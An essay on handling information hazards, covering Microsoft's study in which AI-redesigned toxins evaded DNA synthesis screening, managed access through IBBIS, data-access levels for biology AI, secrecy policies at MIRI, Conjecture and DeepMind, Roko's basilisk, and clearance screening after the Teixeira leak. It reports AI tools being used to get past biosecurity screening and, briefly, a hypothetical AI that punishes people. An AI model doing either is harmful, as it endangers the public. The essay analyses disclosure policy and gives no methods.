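Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Bruce Wittmann, a scientist on his team, began the work as a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, they went first to the leaders of two DNA makers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, to find out whether the companies' screening would catch the designs, and it caught almost none of them.

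Horvitz wanted a concrete example to challenge the people at the workshop, he says in *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025), an article in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech. But when Greg McKelvey, a White House biosecurity official, held the paper there, he said, "You probably don't want to distribute this." The team instead showed it quietly to a few trusted contacts. Horvitz says he always thinks about how people could misuse new technology, yet he apparently still needed a second opinion, so discretion may depend partly on having the right person to ask.

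In a Microsoft podcast, Wittmann said that all the major screening platforms had a first fix within a week or two. That fix might have worked only for the single toxin in the case study, so the team extended its tests to 72 proteins. Around July 2024, the team used the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group with more than 40 members, to tell DNA companies worldwide about the flaw and where to get updated software. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* (2025) says the confidential work on a solution took ten months. The team released a preliminary paper in December 2024, and *Science* published the final version in October 2025.

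Because of the secrecy, a company outside the project that used its own screening software had no way of knowing during those ten months that the software needed a fix. But telling every member of the consortium at the start would have revealed the secret to many more people before anyone knew whether the fix worked in general. James Diggans of Twist, who chairs the consortium, said members were grateful that the team had kept the matter private until it had a solution. He was part of the team, so his description of their reaction is not independent.

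### How much detection improved

After the updates, the software caught 72% of the redesigned proteins on average, according to eWeek's *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*. This is less worrying than it sounds, because the designs varied widely in how likely they were to work, and the software caught nearly all of the most dangerous ones. *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025), an article from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, says it still missed about 3% of those.

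The team used only computer predictions to judge which designs would work and made none of the proteins, so nobody knows how many would be toxic. To find out, the team would have had to make toxins, which would have created a worse hazard than the one it was studying. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on strengthening biosecurity screening for genes*, Natalio Krasnogor of Newcastle University called the risk serious but said that turning a sequence into enough working toxin takes expertise, equipment, time and money.

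The updates do nothing about DNA suppliers that don't screen orders, and they may not keep up with newer design tools. Diggans said the tools in the study were two years old when it was published, and he wanted the study repeated every six months.

### Managed access through IBBIS

Deciding what to publish was harder than fixing the software. Wittmann said the team wrote its first paper within a month and expanded it within two, then spent at least a year and a half working out how to release it. Some of the experts the team consulted wanted full disclosure, while others thought the team should never share such information.

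According to The Tech, *Science* rejected the first submission because the description was too vague for anyone to reproduce the study. Horvitz said the reviewers asked for sensitive details that the team had deliberately left out. The team responded with managed access, in which the paper is public but only vetted applicants can see the most sensitive material. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit, holds that material and runs the scheme. *Science* accepted this, and Microsoft believes *Science* was the first leading journal to formally endorse such an arrangement for an information hazard.

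Tessa Alexanian, the technical lead at IBBIS and a co-author of the paper, described three levels of restricted material:

1. The redesigned protein sequences.
2. Those sequences with a record of which ones the software flagged.
3. The computer code, which would let other researchers repeat the study or build better screening.

The authors sorted the material by asking what each item would let someone do that they could not already do with public tools. This is close to Aird's question about how much difference one more disclosure makes. A list of sequences saves a malicious person some work, and a record of which ones escaped detection saves more. The same test showed that some details were safe to publish, and Alexanian said the final paper contains a lot of information that the preliminary one left out. Having a safe place for the most dangerous material seems to have made the authors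 more open about the rest.

Anyone can apply by giving their identity, affiliation and intended use. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes non-disclosure terms. Alexanian said the process borrows from the checks DNA companies run on their customers, and that most people with a good reason should get access. Applicants without a recognisable institution can explain why they don't have one. IBBIS gives refused applicants its reasons and invites them to reply if they disagree.

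The team gave IBBIS an endowment to fund the scheme in perpetuity, and another trusted organisation would take over if IBBIS could not continue. IBBIS can release material once the risk has fallen.

These checks establish that an applicant is a real scientist with a plausible project, but not that the applicant is discreet. An approved researcher could still leave the files on a shared drive or show them to a curious colleague. The agreement gives people a reason to be careful, but it can't rule out accidents like Anthropic's.

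### What the team took from each field

The team borrowed most of its early approach to handling the findings from computer security. It set up an emergency response group like those that deal with serious software flaws and followed the usual sequence of coordinated disclosure. Its decision to withhold some details indefinitely drew on biosecurity.

The team set no public deadline and took much longer to publish than a software team would have. Under Project Zero's rule at the time, a flaw fixed after two weeks would have become public about six weeks after the first report. Microsoft's team took about 14 months to release even its preliminary paper. Extra testing explains some of the difference, since the first fix covered so little. But the DNA companies had started work immediately, so a deadline would mainly have forced the team to decide sooner what to publish.

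The fix made the flaw much less useful to attackers, but the designs could still help someone who gets DNA from a supplier that doesn't screen. The team therefore had good reason to publish the flaw and withhold the designs.

Alexanian, Beal and Lababidi explain in *Coordinating Vulnerability Disclosure for Biosecurity Sequence Screening Tools* that flaws in screening software tend to affect several tools at once, because they often come from changes in biological knowledge or problems in shared public data. Someone who finds such a flaw may therefore have to tell many companies, including competitors. The Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium, which maintains a shared definition of dangerous sequences, has written data-sharing agreements for these cases and is setting up a permanent working group, so the next team should not have to invent its own process.

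### Objections to the arrangement

Science depends on people being able to check each other's work, and here a committee decides who can. Horvitz replies that the restriction is the purpose of the scheme, because an attacker could also repeat a method that any scientist can repeat. Approved researchers can still replicate the study, but that is enough only if the non-disclosure terms let a researcher who finds a serious mistake say so publicly, even without printing the sequences that prove it. Access to the data also can't show whether the designs would work, which is the study's largest uncertainty.

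Gatekeeping is a more practical worry. The U.S. National Institutes of Health uses committees to control access to human genetic data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that these committees can take months, and that scientists have complained of decisions that seemed arbitrary or aimed at unpopular lines of research. Appeals are difficult or impossible. IBBIS does better by giving its reasons, but applicants who disagree have to complain to IBBIS itself. An outside body that could overrule its decisions would be fairer. It would also help if IBBIS regularly published how many people apply, how long they wait and how many it refuses.

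Other critics could argue that the public part already reveals too much. The paper, the podcast and the press coverage made it widely known that AI could help people get past DNA screening, which is an attention hazard regardless of what IBBIS keeps private. Jacob Beal, who works on screening software at RTX BBN Technologies and helped with the fix, argued that there is no point in hiding the finding from people who could already repeat it. This is true of experts who have already thought of the idea, but not of those who have the skill and never considered using it this way.

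The better defence of publication is that the warning was useful and came after the fix. Alexanian said that scientists who had signed commitments on responsible protein design found the paper more convincing than earlier ones, many of which contained little data, often because of concern about information hazards. Companies that had not updated their software also needed a reason to do so. Daniel McCluskey of the University of Hertfordshire called the finding "something to be aware of, but not to be alarmed about". That seems fair, since a fix existed, though a similar paper published in October 2023, before the fix, would have deserved more alarm.

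### Access levels for data used to train AI

IBBIS controls access to the results of one study. Several proposals from 2026 would restrict access to whole categories of biological data, because AI models learn about biology from such data much as chatbots learn from text. Some developers already leave data on viruses out of training. Bloomfield and colleagues cite two models, ESM3 and Evo 2, that did worse on tasks involving viruses as a result. But Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) points out that if the data remain online, other people can download a model and train it on them. When some of Bloomfield's co-authors gave Evo 2 extra training on viruses that infect people, it recovered some of the lost ability.

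Bloomfield and colleagues therefore want to control the data before developers get it. They propose five Biosecurity Data Levels:

| Level | Examples of data | Conditions of access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The vast majority of biological data | None |
| 1 | Genetic sequences of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with logs and download limits |
| 2 | Data on which species an animal virus can infect | Verified identity and a hardware key |
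| 3 | Data on how human viruses spread or cause disease | Approval of the intended use, within a secure system |
| 4 | Data on altered viruses that are more dangerous to people than the natural ones | Advance screening, within a secure system |

At the top two levels, researchers would send their code to a secure system that holds the data, and only checked results could leave. Health researchers already use systems like this to study medical records. This would address the weakness in the IBBIS scheme, because an approved but careless person would have no copy to lose. Providers could also watch for suspicious behaviour, such as large downloads in the week before someone leaves their job. Such a check might have flagged Linwei Ding's last downloads at Google.

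Scientists would classify their data before collecting it, and a local committee would review the decision within a guaranteed time. An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules, and scientists could appeal to a separate body. The rules would cover private companies as well as government-funded laboratories, closing the gap that let the horsepox project proceed without federal review. Authorities would also lift the restrictions on any pathogen causing a major outbreak, an exception that the H5N1 dispute shows is important.

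Bloomfield and colleagues want rules that leave little room for personal judgment. They criticise American policy for asking scientists whether an experiment is "reasonably anticipated" to make a pathogen more infectious, a question that different people will answer differently. Yet their own definitions of levels 1 to 4 use the same phrase. They acknowledge that the board would have to replace these definitions with specific families of virus, types of data and quantities. Until it did, scientists would still have to rely on their own judgment.

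Related proposals differ mainly in what they would control. *Biological Data Governance in an Age of AI*, a policy article in *Science*, also favours restrictions on a narrow set of pathogen data. Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, would apply access levels to the AI tools themselves. NTI, which published their framework, answers the gatekeeping objection by calling for transparent and consistent criteria for who counts as a legitimate user. Judd (2026), in a memo for the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, argues that a federal system could make data both safer and easier to use, because so much American biological data now sits in separate, incompatible collections.

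All these schemes would be weaker if AI models could learn dangerous biology from harmless data. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that a model needs data closely related to a task to do it well, but note that some models can already predict from genetic sequences alone how well viruses will thrive. Jaime Yassif of NTI considers it an open question whether controls on data about human pathogens would be enough or would have to cover much more of biology. Narrow controls would inconvenience few scientists but might not stop a capable model, while broad ones would require thousands of ordinary biologists to apply for data they can now download.

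## Information hazard policies at MIRI, Conjecture and in the wider community

AI safety researchers often have to decide whether to share a half-finished idea without knowing whether it would make AI systems safer, more capable, or both. Two organisations have published policies for handling such ideas. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, kept most of its research private unless it saw a reason to release it. Conjecture, an AI safety startup, sorted its projects by who could know about them.

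### MIRI's private research

In *2018 Update* (2018), MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, announced that most of the organisation's research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that results would stay internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit. At the time, AI researchers routinely posted their papers online. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) called the policy the most extreme reaction yet to worries about what open publication might lead to.

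MIRI was trying to find concepts clear enough to describe the problem of aligning AI, and Soares used two analogies for what might happen if it succeeded. In interval arithmetic, a computer calculates an upper and a lower bound for each result, showing how large the error could be. This makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, so its inventor could safely tell everyone. Probability theory was central to the discovery of modern machine learning, even though someone can build an image classifier without thinking much about the theory. Soares thought that nobody could tell in advance which of the two a new insight would resemble, and that finding out might take years.

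MIRI's policy was also meant to help its researchers think. They had been avoiding ideas whose consequences they had not yet worked out, because they knew that an insight might speed up AI. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone understood that nothing would be shared outside. Discretion normally requires people to consider an idea's dangers before telling anyone, but the new policy let researchers discuss the idea with colleagues first and consider its dangers later, before releasing it outside MIRI.

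Soares also gave more ordinary reasons. Explaining early ideas took time, and he doubted that outsiders would get much from them. He expected the policy to make it harder to recruit researchers, attract donors and get useful criticism, but thought it would speed up the research overall.

Two years later, MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) reported that the private research Soares had been most excited about had "largely failed", partly because it was moving too slowly. He was unsure whether to blame the execution, the difficulty of the problem or the underlying theory. The problem may have been too hard, so this doesn't show that secrecy slowed the work, but secrecy did make the failure less useful to others. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* says that in some areas nobody really knows what MIRI tried or why it didn't work, so another team could spend years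 on the same dead end.

Thomas Kwa joined a small MIRI team in September 2022 and later described its rules in *Thomas Kwa’s MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023), an online conversation that several teammates joined. Members could share their own ideas freely, but they needed approval from Soares, the team's mentor, to share his ideas outside the team. Because the team's purpose was to learn how Soares thought, members struggled to separate their ideas from his. Sharing anything would have required a long conversation about where each part of it came from, which discouraged them from sharing at all. When they finally discussed the work with Buck Shlegeris, another safety researcher, Kwa heard about problems that would have led him to leave the project earlier had he known of them.

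Soares also withheld most of his detailed ideas from the team because he thought those ideas were close to capability insights. Kwa thought the team was overly cautious and could have worked openly until it began to produce impressive results, but his teammate Jeremy Gillen found the restrictions basically reasonable. Kwa's alternative assumes that researchers would notice they were making progress before they published anything dangerous. He thought a sudden breakthrough was unlikely, and he was probably right about a team that was stuck.

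In 2023 MIRI shifted to trying to persuade governments to halt progress towards AI smarter than people, and it described candid communication as a good default for this work. According to MIRI's *Research*, alignment research is now a fairly small part of its activities. MIRI's newsletter *Announcing* (2026) links to six new papers on AI governance that anyone can read. MIRI could become more open without deciding that its earlier secrecy had been a mistake, because a proposal for a treaty doesn't help anyone train a model, and governments are unlikely to act on arguments they can't read.

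### Conjecture's three levels

Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy* (2022) covers only information that could speed up AGI development, such as code that trains networks faster. It explicitly excludes facts that would merely embarrass the company, so managers can't use it to hide bad news. Staff may not reveal that Conjecture uses, or is even interested in, a known method for training networks faster, because that would draw attention to the method. By this standard, the person who told The Information that OpenAI was using recurrent depth disclosed a hazard, even though the technique was public.

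Every project has one of three levels:

| Level | Who may know | Who must agree to make it less restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | Individuals named on a written list | All members of the project and the coordinator |
| Private | Named groups, such as the whole company or another laboratory | All members of the project and a strong majority of trusted outsiders |
| Public | Anyone | Does not apply |

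The coordinator, originally Conjecture's chief executive, Connor Leahy, has access to every secret and private project. The coordinator and the project's leader choose a level for each new project. The coordinator also settles disputes about who may join a secret project and decides whether a leak was deliberate. Conjecture promised to dismiss anyone who leaked deliberately, including executives, but to treat mistakes differently. If Leahy himself were suspected, the next person in a fixed order would judge the case.

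At OpenAI, the dispute with the three researchers was partly about who had approved what. Conjecture's staff at least know whom to ask for approval, but the company also tells them to share secret and private information by word of mouth where possible and keep it out of writing. This prevents accidents like Anthropic's, but if an employee and the coordinator later disagree about what the coordinator allowed, there may be no record to settle it.

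Conjecture justifies the lists by arguing that "trust does not scale". If each of 30 people has a 95% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all 30 do so is 21%. At 99% each, it is 74%. The same arithmetic underlies the unilateralist's curse. Dividing a company into small teams makes any single secret less likely to leak, but does not reduce the chance that someone in the company leaks something.

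Suppose the 30 people work in six teams of five, each team has one secret, and each person has a 95% chance of keeping it. Each secret has a 77% chance of staying secret, but the chance that all six do is still 21%, because all 30 people still know something they could leak. However, each leak exposes less. If anyone who leaks gives away everything they know, the company will lose about 1.4 of its six secrets on average, compared with 4.7 if everyone knew all six. The coordinator is the weak point, because one careless coordinator could leak all six.

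### One discovery at each level

Suppose a small laboratory with Conjecture's policy has a public project on why a language model misspells place names. While working on it, a researcher named Ana notices that rounding certain numbers inside the model halves its training time. She tells only the project leader and the coordinator. They open a secret project with a list of four people, including the coordinator, and move Ana's notes to a folder that only those four can open. They agree that colleagues may be told only that the project needs extra computers in May.

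If a colleague asks Ana what she is working on, she may say only that it is a secret project. If she wants an expert on computer arithmetic to check the result, she first asks the project leader, and then every member has a chance to object. The coordinator settles any objection and can veto the expert even if everyone else agrees.

A year later, the four decide that another safety lab should test whether the rounding makes models harder to monitor. They make the project private and add that lab to the access document. Staff at both labs can now discuss the rounding with each other but can't post about it on a forum.

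Then a university publishes the same trick. Ana's laboratory can make its project public if all the members and most of the trusted outsiders agree. They still have to consider that going public would reveal to rivals that a serious laboratory found the trick worth using.

Ana had to make the first decision here alone, by recognising that something she noticed while studying spelling was a capability insight. Other people share in all the later decisions. Conjecture tells staff to treat a possible hazard as real until they have checked with the project leader. But it also lets them discuss an idea freely if it would help safety and they judge it very unlikely to improve capabilities. An employee who hears a stranger at a conference describing something close to a secret project may warn the stranger, but only if confident of revealing nothing. This too is the employee's own judgement, and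 people who most overestimate their own discretion are likely to get it wrong.

The procedure also makes it easier to make a project secret than to release it. Anyone can ask to start a project as secret, and the coordinator needs a good reason to refuse. Afterwards, any one member can block its release. Project leaders check the access lists every quarter, but secrecy has no fixed end date, unlike under Project Zero's rules. If projects became public on a set date unless someone renewed the restriction, members would have to justify continued secrecy.

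Conjecture is unusually direct about hiring for discretion. Its notes for staff say the company should by default avoid employing people who have difficulty keeping secrets. Conjecture also acknowledges that it can't rely on candidates to report this difficulty, because most people are bad at predicting how they would behave. The notes list circumstances that make a leak more likely, such as a frightening or long-running project, or having no trusted friend who is also allowed to know about it. They suggest adding someone who knows the project only in outline and can offer emotional support. If Conjecture is right, discretion depends partly on working conditions, and an employer may make a discreet person less discreet by isolating them.

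### Deferring to other people's worries

*Don’t Share Information Exfohazardous on Others’ AI-Risk Models* addresses a case that company policies don't settle, in which someone from another organisation tells a researcher about an idea they consider dangerous. It proposes that the researcher keep the idea to themselves, even if they think the worry is absurd. (An "exfohazard" is information that is harmless for one person to know but dangerous if widely known.) It argues that safety researchers disagree deeply about how AI could cause a catastrophe, and that whoever is right probably looks wrong to most of the others. If everyone repeats whatever seems harmless to them, either someone will eventually repeat something dangerous or people will stop confiding in anyone who doesn't already agree with them.

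The proposal makes an exception for people who already knew the idea or later discover it themselves. Without it, a stranger could stop a listener from ever mentioning birds again by declaring them a dangerous subject.

One reader objected that the rule as first worded went much further. If Alice described her research to a colleague, and Bob, who had no part in the conversation, thought the research was hazardous, the colleague would have to stay silent. The most worried person in the field could then veto what everyone else discussed. The proposal's author replied that only the person who shared the information can impose the restriction, and only until the listener would have learned it anyway. If Alice confides something in March that her colleague would have heard at a public lecture in May, the colleague can talk about it from May.

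With that correction, the rule is close to ordinary confidentiality and seems reasonable. However, people have to guess at what point they would otherwise have learned something, and the author admits that a hint can lead someone to an idea they then believe they found alone. The rule also protects unfounded worries from criticism, since a listener who thinks the danger is imaginary can't publish an argument against it. Before explaining the idea, a considerate speaker would therefore ask whether the listener is willing to keep it secret.

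### Roko's basilisk

In July 2010 a user called Roko posted an argument on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. According to *Roko's basilisk*, a history of the episode, Roko suggested that a powerful future AI might have a reason to punish people who had imagined it but had not helped to create it. If so, reading the argument would put someone at risk. The hazard differs from that of a capability insight because the supposed victim is the reader.

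Most of the other users who commented rejected the argument, pointing out that once the AI existed, it would gain nothing by punishing people for past decisions. But the forum's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, wrote an angry reply in capital letters, deleted the post and banned the subject for several years. Other websites then began writing about the idea. A popular webcomic mentioned it in 2014, and the magazine *Slate* called it "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time".

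The ban also prevented forum members from correcting the story. Many outsiders concluded that forum members believed the argument, or that Roko was trying to frighten people into funding AI research, though he had argued against building such an AI. Yudkowsky later explained that he had thought Roko's version was obviously wrong but worried that some variant might work. He was also shocked that someone who believed they had found a harmful idea would post it in public.

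Yudkowsky's principle that people shouldn't publish ideas they think will hurt readers was sensible, but his public outburst created an attention hazard. *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, written after the ban had ended, argues that if he thought someone might repair the argument, he should not have used it to teach a lesson in public, and if he thought nobody could, the continuing ban served little purpose. A private message to Roko and a quiet deletion would have drawn much less notice.

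A commenter on that article warned against concluding that suppression always fails, because nobody hears about the cases where it works. The commenter recalled a technology forum where an automatic filter removed every post about Tesla for over a year before anyone noticed. Quiet removal is probably more effective than a public ban, but it is easier to abuse, since users can't object to a decision they don't know about.

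### When caution feeds on itself

Some critics within effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, think its biosecurity specialists have become much too reticent. Experienced people in the field disagree about what counts as hazardous, and often can't explain a particular judgment without revealing what they want to protect. Newcomers therefore can't learn what is safe to discuss by trial and error. They stop asking questions, defer to senior colleagues and concentrate on the few projects that everyone considers safe to talk about, such as better masks and ultraviolet disinfection. By the time they become senior, they have had little practice at making these judgments, so they are likely to be at least as cautious with the next group.

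Secrecy also leaves arguments untested. The critics give the example of stockpiling powered respirators, which are masks with a fan that supplies filtered air. Enough for 1% of the world's population would cost about $40 billion at $500 each, and they last only around five years. Whether the stockpile is worthwhile depends on how likely an extreme pandemic is and whether ordinary masks would fail in one, and specialists avoid discussing these details. A government official who hears the recommendation without the reasoning can't check it and may become suspicious. One professor sympathetic to the movement couldn't see how people expected to solve a problem whose nature they would not discuss.

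These complaints come mostly from conversations, so they don't show how common the problem is. Secrecy is also only one cause. A grantmaker in the field agreed that the field was too closed, but blamed much of this on the time it takes to write things up, donor relations and public relations. An organisation can address those without deciding anything about hazards.

*I Would Have Solved Alignment*, a 2023 critique, argues that people can describe almost any research as speeding up AI, and that the fear of speeding it up is paralysing AI safety researchers. MIRI's researchers had reported a similar problem before 2018, but MIRI responded by becoming more secretive towards the outside world.

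The biosecurity critics suggest a written manual on what counts as hazardous, a hotline for newcomers to ask a trusted person whether an idea is safe to discuss and where, and a closed online forum for more sensitive conversations. They offer these as quick ideas and have no evidence that the ideas would work.

A manual would help most with common questions, such as whether someone may discuss the cost of masks. It can't be very specific about the worst dangers, because a detailed list would itself be an attention hazard. A hotline can deal with specific cases, much as Conjecture's coordinator does. Eric Horvitz got this kind of help when a White House official advised him not to hand out his paper on DNA screening. But whoever answers the hotline would learn many people's most dangerous ideas, and if that person is too cautious, everyone who asks will become too cautious as well. Publishing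 anonymised versions of the harmless questions, with the answers and reasons, would let other people challenge the advice and would gradually build up the manual.

### Publication limits at large AI companies

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. The newspaper spoke to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). According to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), "strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months, and researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One researcher could not imagine the company now releasing the transformer papers, which described the design behind most modern language models.

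According to the summary in *Shifting Tides*, DeepMind replied that the process lets researchers find out early what they can publish, which avoids wasted effort, and that the company still publishes hundreds of papers a year.

These rules resemble Conjecture's, but *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) describes their aim as keeping a competitive advantage. People who think AI is advancing too quickly might still welcome the result, since secrecy slows the spread of capability insights even when the motive is profit. But commercial secrecy gives a company no reason to be open about safety. In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of breaking its safety pledges by delaying the safety report for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model, according to Nolan's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (2025). Nothing public connects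 the delay with the publication rules, but a sensible policy would slow the release of new training methods without slowing safety reports.

Some Google DeepMind contracts stop departing staff from working elsewhere in the industry for up to a year, according to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent ‘In Despair’ Reportedly About Google DeepMind’s Noncompete Rules* (2025). Google defends such terms as standard. The delay makes the company less reliant on former employees' discretion, because much of what they know will be out of date by the time a rival hires them. But it also penalises employees who would have kept the secrets anyway.

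Need-to-know limits inside a company prevent leaks by keeping people from learning the information in the first place. Large companies have trouble maintaining these limits, judging by Linwei Ding's theft at Google and Jasmine Wang's account of her email access at OpenAI. Strict limits can also hinder research. Kwa thought his team at MIRI would have been more likely to succeed if Soares had told it everything he was thinking.

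DeepMind's rules take the decision to publish a paper away from its authors, but someone still has to judge which papers are "strategic". The rules apply only to papers, so researchers must still decide for themselves what to say when someone at a conference asks about their work.

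## The Teixeira leak and what screening can predict

Every policy on sensitive information leaves something to the judgment of individual staff, so employers want to know in advance whose judgment is good. The American government has tried to predict this for decades. In 2009 about 2.4 million people had access to its classified information, according to the National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009). In June 2021 the government gave a top-secret clearance to Jack Teixeira, a 19-year-old who maintained computers for the Massachusetts Air National Guard. The FBI estimated that he was posting classified material in an online chat group as early as February 2022.

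The Air Force Inspector General's *Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (2023) gives the fullest account of how this happened. Teixeira first posted paragraphs he had rewritten, then, around January 2023, began posting photographs of top-secret documents, some of which described troop locations in a current war. He took the documents home because he worried about being caught copying them at work. The FBI arrested him in April 2023. He pleaded guilty the next year, and a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison. Nothing public suggests that anyone paid him or that he meant to expose wrongdoing. The group talked about wars and world politics, and he seems to have wanted to impress its members.

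### What the check found and what colleagues saw

Investigators doing the background check found some negative information about Teixeira, but the officials who weighed it decided that it did not rule him out. Prosecutors later told a court that his high school had suspended him in 2018 after a classmate heard him talk about guns and Molotov cocktails. If the investigators knew about the suspension, it gave them reason to worry about violence but little idea whether he could keep a secret.

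The Inspector General thought the information might have justified extra monitoring. However, agencies do not routinely share such details with the unit where a person works, so Teixeira's supervisors knew only that he had passed. They then saw warning signs of their own:

| Date | What colleagues saw | What the unit did |
|---|---|---|
| July or August 2022 | Teixeira reading intelligence on top-secret sites | Told his supervisor, but wrote nothing down |
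| 15 September 2022 | Teixeira copying something from intelligence reports onto a sticky note | Told him to shred it and stop such research, but never checked the note or whether he shredded it |
| 25 October 2022 | Teixeira asking very detailed questions at a briefing, and trying to answer others with what seemed to be secret information | Ordered him again to stop |
| 30 January 2023 | Teixeira reading intelligence again | Gave security officials a much milder version of events |

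Three people who knew they had to report such incidents deliberately held back, and the Inspector General found that members of the unit feared security officials might "overreact". A proper report might have shortened the leak by several months, and a report in September would have come before the photographs. Reporting could not have prevented the leak, because Teixeira had apparently been posting for about five months before anyone noticed him reading intelligence.

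Teixeira's supervisors did not know about the posts, according to CBS News' *Air Force watchdog finds alleged Pentagon leaker Jack Teixeira's unit "failed"*. They saw him as a young technician who read too much. The unit had partly encouraged this by inviting its computer staff to weekly intelligence briefings to show them why their work mattered. Many people in the unit assumed that anyone with a clearance and a login could read whatever was on the network. At night, Teixeira's crew of three mostly answered the phones and kept the air conditioning running, often without supervision, and nobody monitored what they printed. The Air National Guard later disciplined 15 people, from sergeants to colonels, and relieved the wing's commander of command, according to MPR News' *The Air National Guard disciplines 15 members in wake of Discord* (2023).

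Teixeira's curiosity alone would have been weak evidence against him, since good computer security researchers are very curious too. His unit should have been more worried that he kept looking at classified material after two direct orders to stop. No background check could have revealed that, because nobody had yet given him secrets or told him to leave them alone.

### What clearance rules examine

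American agencies use the Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017) to decide who may see classified information. The thirteen guidelines cover allegiance, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behaviour, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, crime, the handling of protected information, outside activities and the use of computers. Officials weigh these together, which they call the "whole-person concept", and resolve any doubt in favour of national security. If a concern is manageable, they can grant a clearance with conditions such as extra monitoring or restricted access.

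Officials have to consider seven traits, including honesty, judgment and discretion, but discretion has no guideline of its own. Most of the thirteen guidelines concern reasons why someone might betray a secret or give in to pressure, such as heavy debts. Guideline K, on handling protected information, comes closest to discretion. It covers a company's confidential material as well as the government's, and treats both careless and deliberate disclosure as concerns, whether to friends, the media or people at a conference. Other warning signs are trying to see material outside one's need to know, and remaining lax after a manager has given advice.

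Guideline K also lists points in a person's favour. The mistake may be old, the instructions may have been unclear, or the person may have responded well to retraining. An accidental violation counts for less if the person reported it promptly, nothing suggests that information got out, and it isn't part of a pattern.

An AI company could use these criteria almost unchanged. A company applying them would largely excuse Jasmine Wang for opening an executive's email at OpenAI, if her account of the incident is complete. By contrast, Teixeira's conduct by January 2023 matched several of the warning signs. But the criteria work only for people who have already been trusted with secrets. Teixeira enlisted as a teenager, with almost no history to assess under the guideline most relevant to what he later did.

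Guideline K rarely decides a case, even for people with longer records. Only three of the roughly 462 initial decisions that the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals posted in 2021 involved it, according to ClearanceJobs' *Handling Classified National Security Information*. These were disputed cases, so they don't measure how often people mishandle secrets. But they suggest that a clearance mostly shows that officials found nothing too alarming about the holder's money, habits, loyalties and past, though an AI company might take it as proof of discretion.

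### The biosecurity board's finding on reliability programmes

In 2008 the FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an army laboratory, had sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. The government then asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which later reviewed the H5N1 papers, how to ensure that people who work with the most dangerous pathogens are reliable. One option was a compulsory national programme like those for staff who handle nuclear and chemical weapons. Those programmes can include psychological, lie detector and drug tests, credit checks and continuing monitoring.

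NSABB's *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* (2009) explains why the board decided against it. The board listed the characteristics it wanted, such as sound judgment, emotional stability, a good attitude to security rules and freedom from vulnerability to coercion, and looked for ways to measure them. Some were extremely hard to measure objectively, and it was unclear whether they predicted who would be a threat. The board found "little evidence" that assessments beyond the existing checks would identify such a person.

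The board thought credit checks were "essentially meaningless" for a workforce that ranges from indebted graduate students to senior professors. Psychological tests can often detect major mental illness, but the board thought malevolent intent was extremely difficult, if not impossible, to identify. It also feared that a burdensome programme would drive good scientists away and isolate those who stayed, which might make an insider attack more likely.

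Screening may still be useful despite this finding. So few scientists have deliberately released a pathogen that nobody could collect enough cases to validate a test. The board was also looking for saboteurs and thieves, and people who talk carelessly are presumably much more common, which should make them easier to study.

The existing check searches government databases for crimes, links to terrorism and a few other disqualifying facts, and fewer than 1% of applicants fail it. NSABB took this as a sign that laboratories were already turning away unsuitable people before they applied. The National Research Council pointed out that the low failure rate could equally mean the check is too lenient, and that nobody can tell which explanation is right without knowing how many applicants are dangerous.

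### How well hiring tests predict behaviour

Companies have more evidence about screening for ordinary jobs. Psychologists measure a test's predictive validity as the correlation between people's scores and their later behaviour, from 0 for a useless test to 1 for a perfect predictor. In a structured interview, every candidate answers the same job-related questions and the interviewer scores them on a fixed scale. A situational judgment test describes a problem at work and asks what the candidate would do. Integrity tests ask about past misconduct and attitudes to theft, or about traits such as dependability.

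The table gives estimates from two reviews. *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) covers job performance. *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests* (Van Iddekinge and colleagues, 2012) combines 104 studies and covers both job performance and counterproductive behaviour, such as theft and absence. The last column converts each correlation into the share of top-half scorers who are also in the better half of staff, which would be 50% by chance. The conversion assumes that scores and behaviour follow bell curves.

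| Method | Outcome | Correlation | In the better half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | Job performance | 0.42 | 64% |
| Integrity test | Job performance | 0.31 | 60% |
| Situational judgment test | Job performance | 0.26 | 58% |
| Integrity test | Misconduct that staff admit | 0.42 | 64% |
| Integrity test | Misconduct in employers' records | 0.15 | 55% |

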